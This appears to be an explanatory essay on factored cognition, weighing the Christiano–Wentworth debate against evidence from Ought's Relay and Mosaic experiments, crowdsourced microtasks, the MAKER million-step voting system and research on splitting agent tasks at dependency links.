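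Such failures don't require bad intentions. *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* describes a car dealership where the marketing department advertises particular cars, but the salespeople don't know which ones when customers call, because the two groups rarely talk. Even if they talked more often, someone would have to put the information into a form the salespeople could use.

Wentworth sees the high cost of lawyers, accountants and programmers as evidence that interfaces are scarce, since much of their work is translating what people want into terms that fit a complicated system. He also argues that anyone who could reliably find new ways to divide problems would make a lot of money. This is good evidence about people but weaker evidence about AI workers, because clients pay experts partly for their years of training, and a single model can have the training of all three professions. But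 copies of the model face the same difficulty when they have read different documents and have to explain them to each other. Steven Byrnes likewise found that members of engineering teams needed largely overlapping knowledge of the task.

### The lawyer and the business owner

Cotra proposed experiments in which a person without expert knowledge works with a model that has it, to see whether the pair can match a human expert. Wentworth thought ordinary business had already shown the likely result. When a business owner and a lawyer write a contract together, he expected a much worse contract than one person with both kinds of knowledge would write. He had no measurements, but said he had seen the same problem with product designers who couldn't code and with people choosing a mortgage.

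Suppose a baker agrees to supply a café for a year. She tells her lawyer the price and the quantities, but not that the lease on her oven ends in March, because she doesn't realise that it affects the contract. The lawyer doesn't ask, because he doesn't know how bakeries get their ovens. A baker who knew contract law would have added a clause about the lease. A checklist with a question about rented equipment would also have worked, but somebody would have had to think of including that question.

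Defenders of HCH hope that a large enough group of copies could do as well as one person who studied the law for a year. One of them compared this to choosing where to buy a house. Each clone of the buyer could examine one feature of one neighbourhood, other clones could combine the reports, and pairwise comparisons could then select the best choice. A critic answered that this assumes problems can be split. The assumption is reasonable for house-hunting, because buyers already know to ask about safety and price. But the baker doesn't know to ask about her oven, and more bakers wouldn't necessarily fix that.

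### Persuasive messages in a large tree

Wentworth's worry that gripping but false messages will reach the top of a tree gets more serious as the tree grows. A crude calculation shows why. Suppose each worker gets answers from two others and passes on a certain kind of message with probability q. There are 2ᵈ workers at depth d, and a message from any one of them reaches the top with probability qᵈ. If a fraction p of them write such a message, the expected number that reach the top is

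p × (2q)ᵈ

The expected number of copies of a false message that reach the top grows with depth whenever q, the chance that a worker passes the message on, is above one half. Suppose one worker in a million writes a false message, and the depth is 30. If workers pass it on 40% of the time, it will almost certainly never reach the top. If it is so gripping that they pass it on 90% of the time, about 45 copies will reach the top.

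The same arithmetic helps true messages spread, so the outcome depends on whether workers pass them on more readily than merely gripping ones. The calculation also assumes that workers decide independently. Shah points out that identical copies would have less office politics, but they probably won't decide independently, because an argument that fools one is likely to fool many others.

Wentworth thought that even honest people tend to conceal evidence against their own answers, which helps those answers spread. He was much more optimistic about groups that can run experiments, because experiments would give them outside information. He expected copies of himself to watch for persuasive nonsense and mostly cope with it, but he wasn't confident, and he was more pessimistic about most other people.

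### One part that cannot be split

Wentworth accepts that people already split many problems well, as in production lines and competitive markets for interchangeable products. A driver can buy petrol without knowing how a refinery works, because the buyer and seller agree on what a litre of petrol is. He was much more optimistic about splitting mathematics than about splitting problems that involve the real world. In his essay on interfaces, he observes that programmers can choose how to divide up a virtual world, but the real world needn't fit their categories.

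He objects to plans that need to split everything. If a project has 200 subproblems, and each independently has a 99% chance of being splittable, there is about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) that all of them can be split. Christiano's own list of problems that might totally kill his approach begins with the possibility that some important parts of thinking are too big to learn safely from a person and also impossible to split safely.

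The 13% figure assumes the group can't get around a subproblem it can't split. Often it could give the subproblem to someone with a week instead of a day, or choose an approach that avoids it. The plan might still work with a few such exceptions, but it wouldn't if the difficult part is something the group has to do constantly, such as judging whether an AI system's proposed action is good.

### Where the two sides expect different results

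The arguments of Yudkowsky, Christiano and Wentworth point to several questions that experiments and past projects can help to answer:

- Can a hand-over note give a new worker most of what the last one learned? Yudkowsky expects this to fail when a subject takes longer to learn than the worker has, while Christiano expects short-lived workers to get there eventually.
- Do small mistakes build up as work passes through many hands, or do other workers catch them? Wentworth expects the most persuasive mistakes to survive.
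- How often does one step depend on the details of another, as conjugate gradient depends on the choice of data? And when it does, can workers find an interface that covers those details?
- Can a group find a new idea in pieces, or can it only use and check ideas that somebody has already found?
- Can workers who each judge one piece tell when the whole is going wrong?
- Are there tasks that a plan cannot do without and that nobody can split?

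## How much a short-lived worker can take over from the last one

From September to November 2018, Ought tested hand-over notes in an experiment called Relay. Programmers took ten-minute turns working on a problem. The first player started with only the problem, and wrote notes in a shared Google document and code in a shared editor. When her time ran out, someone who had seen none of this work took over both. The chain ended when a player computed the right answer.

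The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need some mathematics and a working program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are 190,569,291, so the player needs a quick method of counting them. The website checks answers automatically, so it was clear whether a chain had succeeded. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and expected the relay to be substantially slower.

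The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems and solved four, working a combined 48 hours. Only 25 problems had more than five people work on them in turn. Ought counted 281 turns slightly earlier, or about seven per problem. The average problem got roughly 70 minutes of work, which is within the range a single player would have needed. Most of the 36 unsolved problems are weak evidence against relays, because the players stopped so early.

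### What players found when they took over

The longest chain is stronger evidence, because 41 people spent nearly seven hours on it. The problem, Pandigital Step Numbers, is about numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. The smallest is 9,876,543,210. The players' program recorded which digits a number contained as a row of true-or-false marks. One line set the mark for the first digit to false when it should have been true, so the program would miss the 9 in 9,876,543,210 and leave that number out of the count. The players made substantial progress on the rest of the problem, but the faulty line was still there when the last of them finished.

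A player could have corrected the line in seconds, but to see that it was wrong, she had to understand both the problem and a fairly large program, and she had ten minutes for all of it. Ought also found that players who didn't know each other couldn't be confident that the code they inherited was sound, so each had to either trust it or use her turn to check it.

One participant remembered opening some problems to find ten pages of notes listing everything people had tried but giving no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes, leaving no time even to rephrase them for the next player. The same participant made the most progress when the notes ended with something specific to do. On one problem about primes, the next step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime. A programmer can do that in ten minutes without understanding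 the rest of the problem.

The primality test was a self-contained subtask, although the rules of Relay didn't require players to create any. An earlier player had understood the problem well enough to see that it needed a primality test, so the next player could work on the test without needing the same understanding. But a player might instead leave a note like "find out why the answer is wrong", and then the next player has to read everything.

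Players gradually developed habits that made the notes easier to use. They put labels in square brackets and crossed out failed ideas so that newcomers could skip them. They restated the problem in simpler terms, wrote tests for parts of the program, and listed tasks that were ready to start separately from those that were still too vague. But most players needed several attempts to learn that the best use of a turn may be to leave things in better order for the next player. Ought thought the habits were reasonable, but didn't think it had learned anything substantial about which strategies were most promising.

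After leading the experiment, Ben Goldhaber, who built Relay, wanted players to be able to hide details that the next person didn't need. He also found it useful to decide first what a piece of work should return to whoever asked for it, because the worker then knows what to do and when to stop.

### Two accounts of the same experiment

Wentworth cited Relay in 2022 as evidence that people are bad at splitting problems. A participant had told him that the shared document was mostly useless and that players kept repeating each other's work. Eventually one person, supposedly the same one most times, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth wasn't surprised, given his view of companies.

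If all four successes happened that way, they count against splitting too, because one skilled person did the work alone. But some records look different. On the problem Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work over three turns and got the right answer. Seven people improved a mathematical solution to Empty Chairs without finishing it. Thirteen turns on A Scoop of Blancmange produced an answer that was off by only 0.00000001, which still counts as wrong.

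Goldhaber and his colleagues concluded more narrowly than Wentworth that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than the usual way of solving Project Euler problems. They said "probably" because they had no control group of similar programmers solving the same problems alone. This is a serious gap because the volunteers' skills varied a lot. Some couldn't have solved these problems in any amount of time, so a chain may have failed because nobody in it knew the mathematics, rather than because the work was split.

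Before anyone played, Shah predicted that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would alone to solve one hard problem about cubes, or over 250 hours and 1,500 turns. He guessed that players would never solve it unless one of them could do so outright in ten minutes. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more doable, because a player could explain the approach in less than ten minutes. Even then, he found it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the first four, work out the answer and leave instructions for others to turn into code. Wentworth later heard a similar story.

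Shah and Wentworth expected similar results, but Shah saw them as weaker evidence against factored cognition than Wentworth did. Shah recalled that Ought had deliberately chosen a hard case, and he would have been significantly more optimistic if each player had been given 30 minutes, even on somewhat harder problems.

### Why a longer turn can help so much

A simple model shows why tripling the length of a turn could make such a difference. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose each turn lasts T minutes and a new worker spends the first c minutes catching up. She then has T − c minutes for useful work. If the problem needs W minutes of useful work, the total cost in minutes is

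W × T / (T − c)

The table gives this cost for a problem that needs an hour of useful work.

| Minutes spent catching up | Total with ten-minute turns | Total with thirty-minute turns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 64 |
| 5 | 120 | 72 |
| 8 | 300 | 82 |
| 9.5 | 1,200 | 88 |
| 10 | Never finishes | 90 |

If each worker needs eight minutes to catch up on the last one's work, a thirty-minute worker has 22 minutes left for new work, but a ten-minute worker has only two, so ten-minute workers need five hours to do one hour's work. If catching up takes ten minutes, ten-minute workers make no progress, however many of them there are.

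Better notes therefore help most when workers spend nearly all their time catching up. Cutting the catching-up time from eight minutes to five saves the ten-minute workers three hours and the thirty-minute workers ten minutes. One reader of the Relay results suggested having one player in every few only organise the notes. If this took one turn in four and cut catching up from eight minutes to five, every forty minutes would include fifteen minutes of useful work, and the problem would take 160 minutes instead of 300. Players had already thought of this in at least one Relay document. The organising has to start early, though, because someone who needs all ten minutes to read the notes has no time to reorganise them.

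The model overestimates relays in one respect, because it ignores that notes and code get longer as work goes on. Suppose catching up takes two minutes at the start, and every ten minutes of useful work adds another minute of reading. Ten-minute workers would then complete an hour of useful work in 14 turns, but they would never reach 80 minutes, because by then a new worker would spend her whole turn reading. The group would therefore do fairly well on problems that need an hour of useful work, but couldn't finish any that need 90 minutes.

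Yudkowsky has this kind of limit in mind. Christiano's side can answer that the reading need not grow if each worker reads only what her step requires. The player who wrote the primality test could have ignored most of the document, however long it was. So the limit depends on how often someone can find a next step that requires so little reading.

Reading speed is much less of a problem for AI workers, because a language model can read ten pages within seconds. The hand-over notes still have to contain what the next copy needs, and experiments with AI agents measure whether they do.

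### Ought's question trees

Ought ran its trials with question trees on a web application called Mosaic. A worker who sees only one question has little to read, but she can't look up the wider context if she needs it. Ought (2018) planned a low-effort test of how much this isolation harms the work. About five people would split up a question without seeing each other's work. Ought would compare them with one person who followed the same method but did all the splitting herself, so that she knew the whole problem throughout.

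The twelvefold slowdown that Ought reported at the end of that year is relative to someone who simply reads a passage and answers. It combines the time added by isolation with the time added by splitting the question at all, so it doesn't measure the effect of isolation alone. Ought had also planned for a human manager to hand out the tasks, but this was harder than expected, and the software had to take over the job before the group sessions could go ahead.

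Participants solved only a few of the reading questions they attempted, though Ought believed they could have solved many or all of them with more time. Ought then added "oracles", people with full background information and no time limit, who answered the subquestions that workers could obviously have split further. This let everyone else concentrate on the parts where splitting might fail. But a tree completed with oracles relies on Ought's judgment about which parts were easy.

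According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), tasks of any interesting complexity required extremely large trees of subtasks. This was one reason Ought switched in March 2019 from splitting tasks to splitting the job of judging experts' answers. The trees still grew too large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked through 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months without answering the main question.

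Ought had also hoped that good ways of splitting questions would emerge as more people tried to win the game it had set up. Some useful tactics did emerge, but many worked only in that game. Ought came to think that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, needed to concentrate on strategy for long stretches. This casts some doubt on the idea that short-lived workers can find a good approach by treating it as one more question. It suggests that long-lived workers may have to design the method first, even if short-lived ones can carry it out.

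### Small tasks for paid crowds

Splitting has gone better in crowdsourcing, where someone offers small tasks to many people online. In Soylent, an early system for copy-editing, some workers found passages that needed changing, others proposed changes, and others voted on them. Copy-editing suits this method because an editor can often improve a sentence after reading only the text around it.

In 2011, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used a system called CrowdForge for a harder task, writing short articles about New York City. For each article, one worker wrote an outline, others each found a single fact for one of its headings, and others turned the facts into paragraphs, which the software joined together. The five articles made this way took an average of 36 small tasks each and cost $3.26. Eight other people each wrote a whole article for $3.05. Raters gave the group articles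 an average of 4.01 out of 5, the individual articles 3.75, and the city's entry in Simple English Wikipedia 3.95.

This result doesn't show that splitting saves effort. The researchers matched the pay but not the hours, and someone who gets three dollars for a whole article has little reason to spend long on it. Articles written by one person were only about 60% as long as those written by groups. The task was also easy to split, because a paragraph about the subway can be good even if its writer never sees the one about the city's history. Every writer depended on the outline, however, and in one article a bad outline spoiled the work that followed.

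The same researchers also tried to turn a scientific paper into a news story. They first gave workers the whole paper and asked for its most important finding, but this was too much for one small task. Workers did better when they saw only the abstract and an example of a good opening. The best opening scored 6.25 out of 7 and the worst 1.25. None of the openings mentioned an important finding of the paper, that it is very hard to predict which songs will become popular. A worker who reads only the abstract may well miss this, although one of the paper's writers said that many professional reporters had missed it too.

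### Programming one function at a time

*Microtask Programming* (LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues, 2018) is a closer comparison with Relay, since its programmers also had ten minutes per task. Two small crowds completed 1,008 tasks, averaging under five minutes per task. They wrote 490 lines of code and 149 tests. That is about two tasks per line of code, although many of the tasks were for testing and reviewing.

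These programmers had far less to catch up on than the Relay players. Whoever ordered the program had already specified its main functions and the data that would pass between them. The software then created tasks, each for a single function or test. If a worker changed what information a function needed, the software made new tasks to update every place that used the function. Workers still lacked some context. In an invented example from LaToza and colleagues, a programmer testing a function that moves shapes around a drawing doesn't know which coordinate system the program uses. He asks in the chat, and the person who worked on the function tells him.

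*A controlled experiment on the impact of microtasking on programming* (Aghayi and LaToza, 2022) had the kind of control group that Relay lacked. It randomly assigned 14 developers to work alone with ordinary tools and 14 to work through small tasks in two crowds of seven. All of them spent four hours on a small part of an online shop. A crowd worked 5.76 times as fast as one developer, though productivity per person fell by a factor of 1.3. Reviewers found no significant difference in code quality.

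A 1.3-fold loss is much smaller than Mosaic's twelvefold loss, but it leaves out the effort of preparing the split, which Aghayi and LaToza did not measure. The developers weren't short-lived workers either, since each stayed for the whole session and could remember earlier tasks. They took 44 minutes on average to join the project and complete a first contribution. Developers using ordinary tools needed 164 minutes, but 44 minutes is still longer than four turns of Relay.

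A trial at NTT, a Japanese telecommunications company, had a similar result under more realistic conditions. *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?* (Saito and Aghayi, 2020) describes developers who helped with someone else's project when they had spare time on their own. They made their first contributions in less than two hours and together wrote a small program with few defects, though they had trouble staying motivated. Here too, the tasks came with short, self-contained descriptions based on an existing specification.

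### Giving workers the wider context

Sometimes nobody can write the specification in advance. In *Flash Organizations*, Valentine, Retelny and colleagues report that they first gave paid experts a fixed sequence of tasks, but the teams kept failing at complex, open-ended projects. In their new system, each worker began with a short introduction to the project's purpose and to the tasks before and after her own. She could talk to the others and propose changes to the plan, and a more senior member reviewed her proposals.

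Three groups with 93 workers in total used this system to make an app for ambulance crews, a storytelling card game and a website for planning company workshops. They finished within six weeks. The work took 3,261 hours across 639 tasks, and the groups changed their plans 566 times, nearly once per task.

The experiments differ in how much of the wider task a worker could see, and in who decided how to split it.

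| Experiment | Typical piece of work | What the worker could see | Who decided on the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | Ten minutes | Everything, if she had time to read it | The players, as they went |
| Mosaic in 2018 | 90 seconds | One question and whatever came with it | The participants |
| CrowdForge articles | An outline, a fact or a paragraph | The topic and the material for her own step | The researchers chose the steps and a worker chose the headings |
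| LaToza and colleagues | Under five minutes | One function or test, with a chat for questions | The client and the software |
| Valentine and colleagues | About three hours | The purpose of the project, neighbouring tasks and discussions | Leaders and workers, with frequent changes |

The programmers who saw only one function did well because someone who knew what the whole program was for had already defined the interfaces. In Relay and Mosaic, short-lived workers had to do this themselves, and they struggled. Valentine and colleagues got results on open-ended projects by letting workers see more of the project and giving them longer tasks, so their success is better evidence for ordinary teamwork than for factored cognition.

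Even work that looked easy to divide sometimes needed a person who could see all of it. The makers of the card game hired twelve poets to write short poems, one for each card. A poet could finish a poem without reading anyone else's, and the work went quickly. When the poems came back, the makers decided they wanted a consistent tone across the deck, so they hired another poet to go through all of them.

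## Whether errors add up across many small steps

If workers get each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of completing n steps correctly is 0.99ⁿ. That is 37% for 100 steps, about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps, and about 1 in 10⁴³⁶⁵ for a million. Splitting the work doesn't help by itself, because every step still has to be right. In Relay, one wrong true-or-false mark spoiled the longest chain.

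*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same arithmetic. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing the whole task falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. This is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%, so a worker who makes a tenth as many mistakes can do a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. Mistakes can be reduced by using a better model or by having several workers do each step and comparing their answers, which is much easier when the steps are small.

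### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, compared answers in this way to solve a large version of the Towers of Hanoi. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The puzzle takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves for D disks, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. When one model had to write out all the moves, the best models of 2025 usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero beyond that.

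In MAKER, the system that Meyerson and colleagues built, each worker is a copy of a language model that makes one move. It receives the rules, the previous move, the current position and a complete procedure: if the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The worker replies with its move and the new position, and the system passes both to the next worker.

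Several workers do each step independently, and the system accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to the same answer. The right answer then wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

To see why, take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. Changing every right vote to wrong and every wrong vote to right gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. This new sequence is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely as the original, or (1/99)ᵏ times as likely when p = 0.99.

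| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong answer at each step | Wrong answers expected in the whole puzzle | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | Almost zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | Almost zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.011 | 99% |

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, which was more reliable than this, with about one wrong reply in 1,000. A lead of three was enough, so the system solved the whole puzzle without an error.

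MAKER also discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format. Replies of more than about 700 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) were wrong roughly 10% of the time. In one of them, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. It therefore found three legal moves where there should have been only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of space. The researchers first tried repairing badly formatted replies, but discarding them left fewer steps where the first two votes were both wrong.

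### How the cost grows

Each step needed just over three votes on average, so the run took more than three million replies. If c is the cost of one reply and s is the number of steps, the expected cost is roughly

c × s × k / (2p − 1)

The lead k grows very slowly with the length of the task. With p = 0.99 and a target of 90% for the whole task, k is 2 for a thousand steps, 4 for a million and 5 for a billion. Cheap models are good enough for such easy steps. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4.1 mini would save thousands of dollars compared with the other proprietary models they considered, although one of those, o3-mini, made fewer mistakes. The open model gpt-oss-20B would have been cheaper still, but the service that ran it was less reliable.

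For the same k, giving each worker m moves instead of one multiplies the system's cost by 1/pᵐ⁻¹. At p = 0.99, ten moves per worker raise the cost by 9%, a hundred multiply it by 2.7, and a thousand multiply it by about 23,000. Hardly any worker gets a thousand moves right in a row, so the system needs a huge number of replies before enough of them match.

Relay's players had the opposite problem, because their short turns left no time for new work after they caught up. The cost formula has no term for catching up and assumes that a reply with ten moves costs ten times as much as a reply with one. That is reasonable only when a worker has very little to read.

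### What voting needs

The Towers of Hanoi suits MAKER in five ways. The table compares it with the contract between the baker and the café, where the baker didn't think to tell her lawyer about the lease on her oven.

| What MAKER needs | Towers of Hanoi | The baker's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has already divided the task into steps | Every worker gets the procedure | Somebody has to think of adding a step about rented equipment |
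| The current state fits in a short message | The positions of 20 disks | Anything about the bakery might matter |
| The right answer is likelier than any wrong one | About 999 replies in 1,000 are right | Most drafts may leave out the oven |
| The system can tell whether two answers agree | It looks for identical answers | Two good clauses will rarely have the same wording |
| Mistakes are mostly independent | In two trial runs on 10,000 steps, no step went wrong twice | Everyone who hasn't heard of the lease makes the same omission |

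The procedure comes with the puzzle, so MAKER resembles the clerks who carry out a program without having to find one. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they tested execution rather than insight. In a smaller experiment on multiplication, workers proposed ways to split a problem in two and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with 95% accuracy. This is some evidence that workers can choose the split themselves, though schoolchildren already learn how to split a multiplication. The researchers leave open whether some important problems cannot be split this way, or would take too much computation to split.

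Comparing answers in open-ended work requires judging what they mean. Another model could check whether two draft clauses mean the same thing, but it could also be wrong, and its mistakes would affect which answer is chosen.

Voting lowers accuracy on steps where a wrong answer is more likely than the right one. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right and all the wrong votes agree, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2%. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces change places by sliding and jumping. The puzzle takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. As in MAKER, the models were given the strategy and made one move at a time.

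The models made almost no mistakes on most moves, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the 288-move version of the puzzle in 96% of attempts and the 255-move version in none. The shorter version was harder because it included a position that the model consistently got wrong.

Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by letting workers look further ahead. When the first answers to a step disagree, workers plan eight moves from the current position and from the one before it, and the system tallies the move each plan gives for that step. This raised GPT-5.2's score from 0% to 100% on the 255-move puzzle, so the smallest possible pieces were too small for the hard steps. The method still accepts a wrong move if all the first answers agree on it. Different models had trouble with different positions, so a mixture of models might catch some of these errors.

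Even the Towers of Hanoi run had one step like this, which took 18 votes. Some workers read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, treated disk 14 as the top one, and put disk 13 on it. They wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so the system counted their votes separately, which made it easier for the right answer to get ahead.

### When one model does all the steps

MAKER's workers keep no memory of earlier steps, which is an advantage if a model's earlier mistakes cause new ones. Sinha and colleagues tested whether they do with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. In each turn it receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when they had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, even the best one in the main test,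 Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by turn 15 more than half the time.

The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models stayed accurate with a long history if it was correct, but errors in it still made them less accurate. Limiting the history to the most recent turns helped, because it then contained fewer of the model's own mistakes.

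Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also do far more in one go. GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Majority voting only slightly improved a model without reasoning, perhaps because every vote was based on the same flawed history.

### Do agents have a half-life?

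In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research organisation, estimated how long a task could be before an AI agent's success rate fell to 50%. They measured length by how long the task takes a person, so the figure is not how long an agent can work on its own, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

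*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that the results fit a constant risk of failure for each minute a task takes a human. An agent that succeeds at half of all one-hour tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-hour tasks. The best model in March 2025 had a 50% success rate on tasks of 59 minutes. Under a constant risk, its success rate would be 80% on tasks of 19 minutes, and the measured figure was 15 minutes. For 99% reliability, tasks would have to be shorter than one minute. People did better on long tasks than a constant risk would predict, which might mean they are better at correcting their mistakes.

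Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts a new analysis of the same kind of data, which suggests that the risk of failure is highest at the start of a task and then falls. A forum post, *On economics of ASI agents*, uses this as an argument against splitting tasks, because each new worker would start again where the risk is highest.

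Zhao (2026) points out in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the data cannot support that argument. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 90% risk. Agents will succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. The risk seems to fall sharply after the first hour because the longer successes come mostly from the lower-risk half, even though the risk never changes within any task.

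Zhao then tested the effect of length directly by giving models a chain of simple calculations, each applied to the result of the one before. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model showed a larger drop with longer chains. In a later experiment, Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, and its error rate returned to that of a short task.

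This supports splitting, at least for an artificial task that is easy to cut in half. But the new worker started from a value that Zhao knew to be correct. In ordinary work, somebody has to check the starting value first, or even a careful new worker will continue from any mistake in it.

### What newer models have changed

Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had gpt-oss-120b work through MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a short code. The model made 196 calls to simple tools and carried four large numbers from one call to the next. If each call had a 99% chance of being right, a full run would succeed 14% of the time. On one of the two services that ran the model, 34 runs produced a code, and 21 of those (62%) got it right. Another 71 runs there produced no code, including some that the researchers stopped during development, so 62% overstates how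 dependable the model was.

Pai and Xian also replaced the tools with other copies of the model. Voting among three copies removed most arithmetic mistakes. It could not help when the model in charge passed on a wrong number, because the copies then calculated correctly from that number. Several long runs also skipped the same eight rounds, which voting on each calculation cannot catch. MAKER avoids some of these failures because its workers also vote on the position they hand to the next worker.

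The newest models still get worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write programs for simulated 3D worlds in which each stage has to set off the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 stages as it did on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, so the software around a model also matters. These programs are harder to get right than a list of disk moves, and the fall in scores may partly reflect the difficulty of making more stages fit together. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, describes whether reliability on long tasks improves with scale as an open question.

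Outside puzzles, a mistake need not ruin the task if somebody notices it. If workers make a mistake in 1% of steps but later fix nine out of ten of them, the task can be ten times as long for the same chance of success. But mistakes are harder to find in long records. When *AgentProcessBench* (2026) asked models to find the first error in an agent's work, their accuracy was 11 to 22 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of the records.

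## How dependence between steps decides what can be split

MAKER could give each move in the Towers of Hanoi to a new worker because the worker needed to know only the previous move and the current position of the disks. Few tasks can be done with so little information at each step. One step depends on another when nobody can do it well without knowing what happened in the other. If a step depends on something that happened much earlier, a worker who takes over halfway may not know about it.

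*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses dependence between steps to decide where to split a task. It draws the task as a graph in which each step is a point, and a line joins two steps if the later one depends on the earlier. The later step is dependent if it would fail or need another attempt without the record of the earlier step in the worker's context. The paper splits the task at bridge edges, which are lines that form the only connection between two parts of the graph, because the second part needs the result of just one step from the first.

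### A six-step example

Suppose a club wants to spend a day at a museum.

| Step | What has to happen | Steps it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the members who are coming, and note who is leading the trip | None |
| 2 | Ask them which days they are free | 1 |
| 3 | Choose a day that suits the leaders and as many others as possible | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Choose a museum that is open that day | 3 |
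| 5 | Choose a picnic spot near the museum | 4 |
| 6 | Draw a map of the walk from the museum to the picnic spot | 4 and 5 |

Only the line from step 3 to step 4 connects the first three steps to the last three, so one worker can do steps 1 to 3 and pass the date to another, who does the rest. Cutting the line from step 1 to step 2 would not separate the two steps, because they would still be connected through step 3.

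The cut also reduces how much the agents have to read. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools and reading the results. It normally keeps the record of its work in its context, so it processes that record again at every step. If each step adds one page, an agent that does all six steps reads 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 pages. With two agents, the first reads 0 + 1 + 2 pages. The second starts with the date, which counts as one page, so it reads 1 + 2 + 3 pages, and the total is nine. Yuan and colleagues prove that cutting at a single link never increases this total, as long as whoever makes the cut already knows the whole graph.

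Now suppose some picnic spots have room for only ten people. Step 5 then also depends on step 1, because the worker has to know how many members are coming. Cutting the line from step 3 to step 4 no longer divides the graph, and neither does any other single cut, so by this rule one worker should do everything.

The rule is too strict here, since the first worker could write down the number of people along with the date. But she would have to know that somebody would need the number, and nobody has thought about the picnic yet. The baker who didn't mention the lease on her oven had the same problem.

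A long, strictly sequential task can still be easy to split. If each step depends only on the one before it, a group can cut the task anywhere, as MAKER did, because only one dependency crosses each cut. Tasks are hard to split when later steps depend on many earlier ones.

### Splitting at predicted links

Nobody has the complete graph before the work is done, so a group has to guess where the single links are. After a step, SAIGE, the system that Yuan and colleagues built, estimates which later steps will need the result. If only one step will need it, and that link seems to be the only connection to the work that follows, SAIGE starts a new agent on that work and waits for it to finish. The agents look up each other's results only when they need them.

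The researchers compared SAIGE with a single agent, which keeps the whole task in its context, and with three existing multi-agent systems, in which each agent holds part of it. The table gives the scores when the agents were copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Test | Kind of task | Single agent | Three existing systems | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.1 | Technical jobs at a command line | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
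| NL2Repo Bench | Writing a software library from a description | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
| Deep Research Bench II | Researching a question and writing a report | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| AgentIF-OneDay | Everyday tasks with detailed instructions | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

The existing systems all did worse than a single agent on the two programming tests, and SAIGE only about matched the single agent. SAIGE did best on the other two tests. The pattern was the same with GPT-5.6 Luna, with SAIGE raising the AgentIF-OneDay score from 62.3 to 74.4.

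Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference to how the steps depend on each other. In their records of a typical programming run at the command line, many steps depended on much earlier ones, while in a typical everyday task most steps depended only on the one just before. They found this pattern after seeing the scores, so it is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it.

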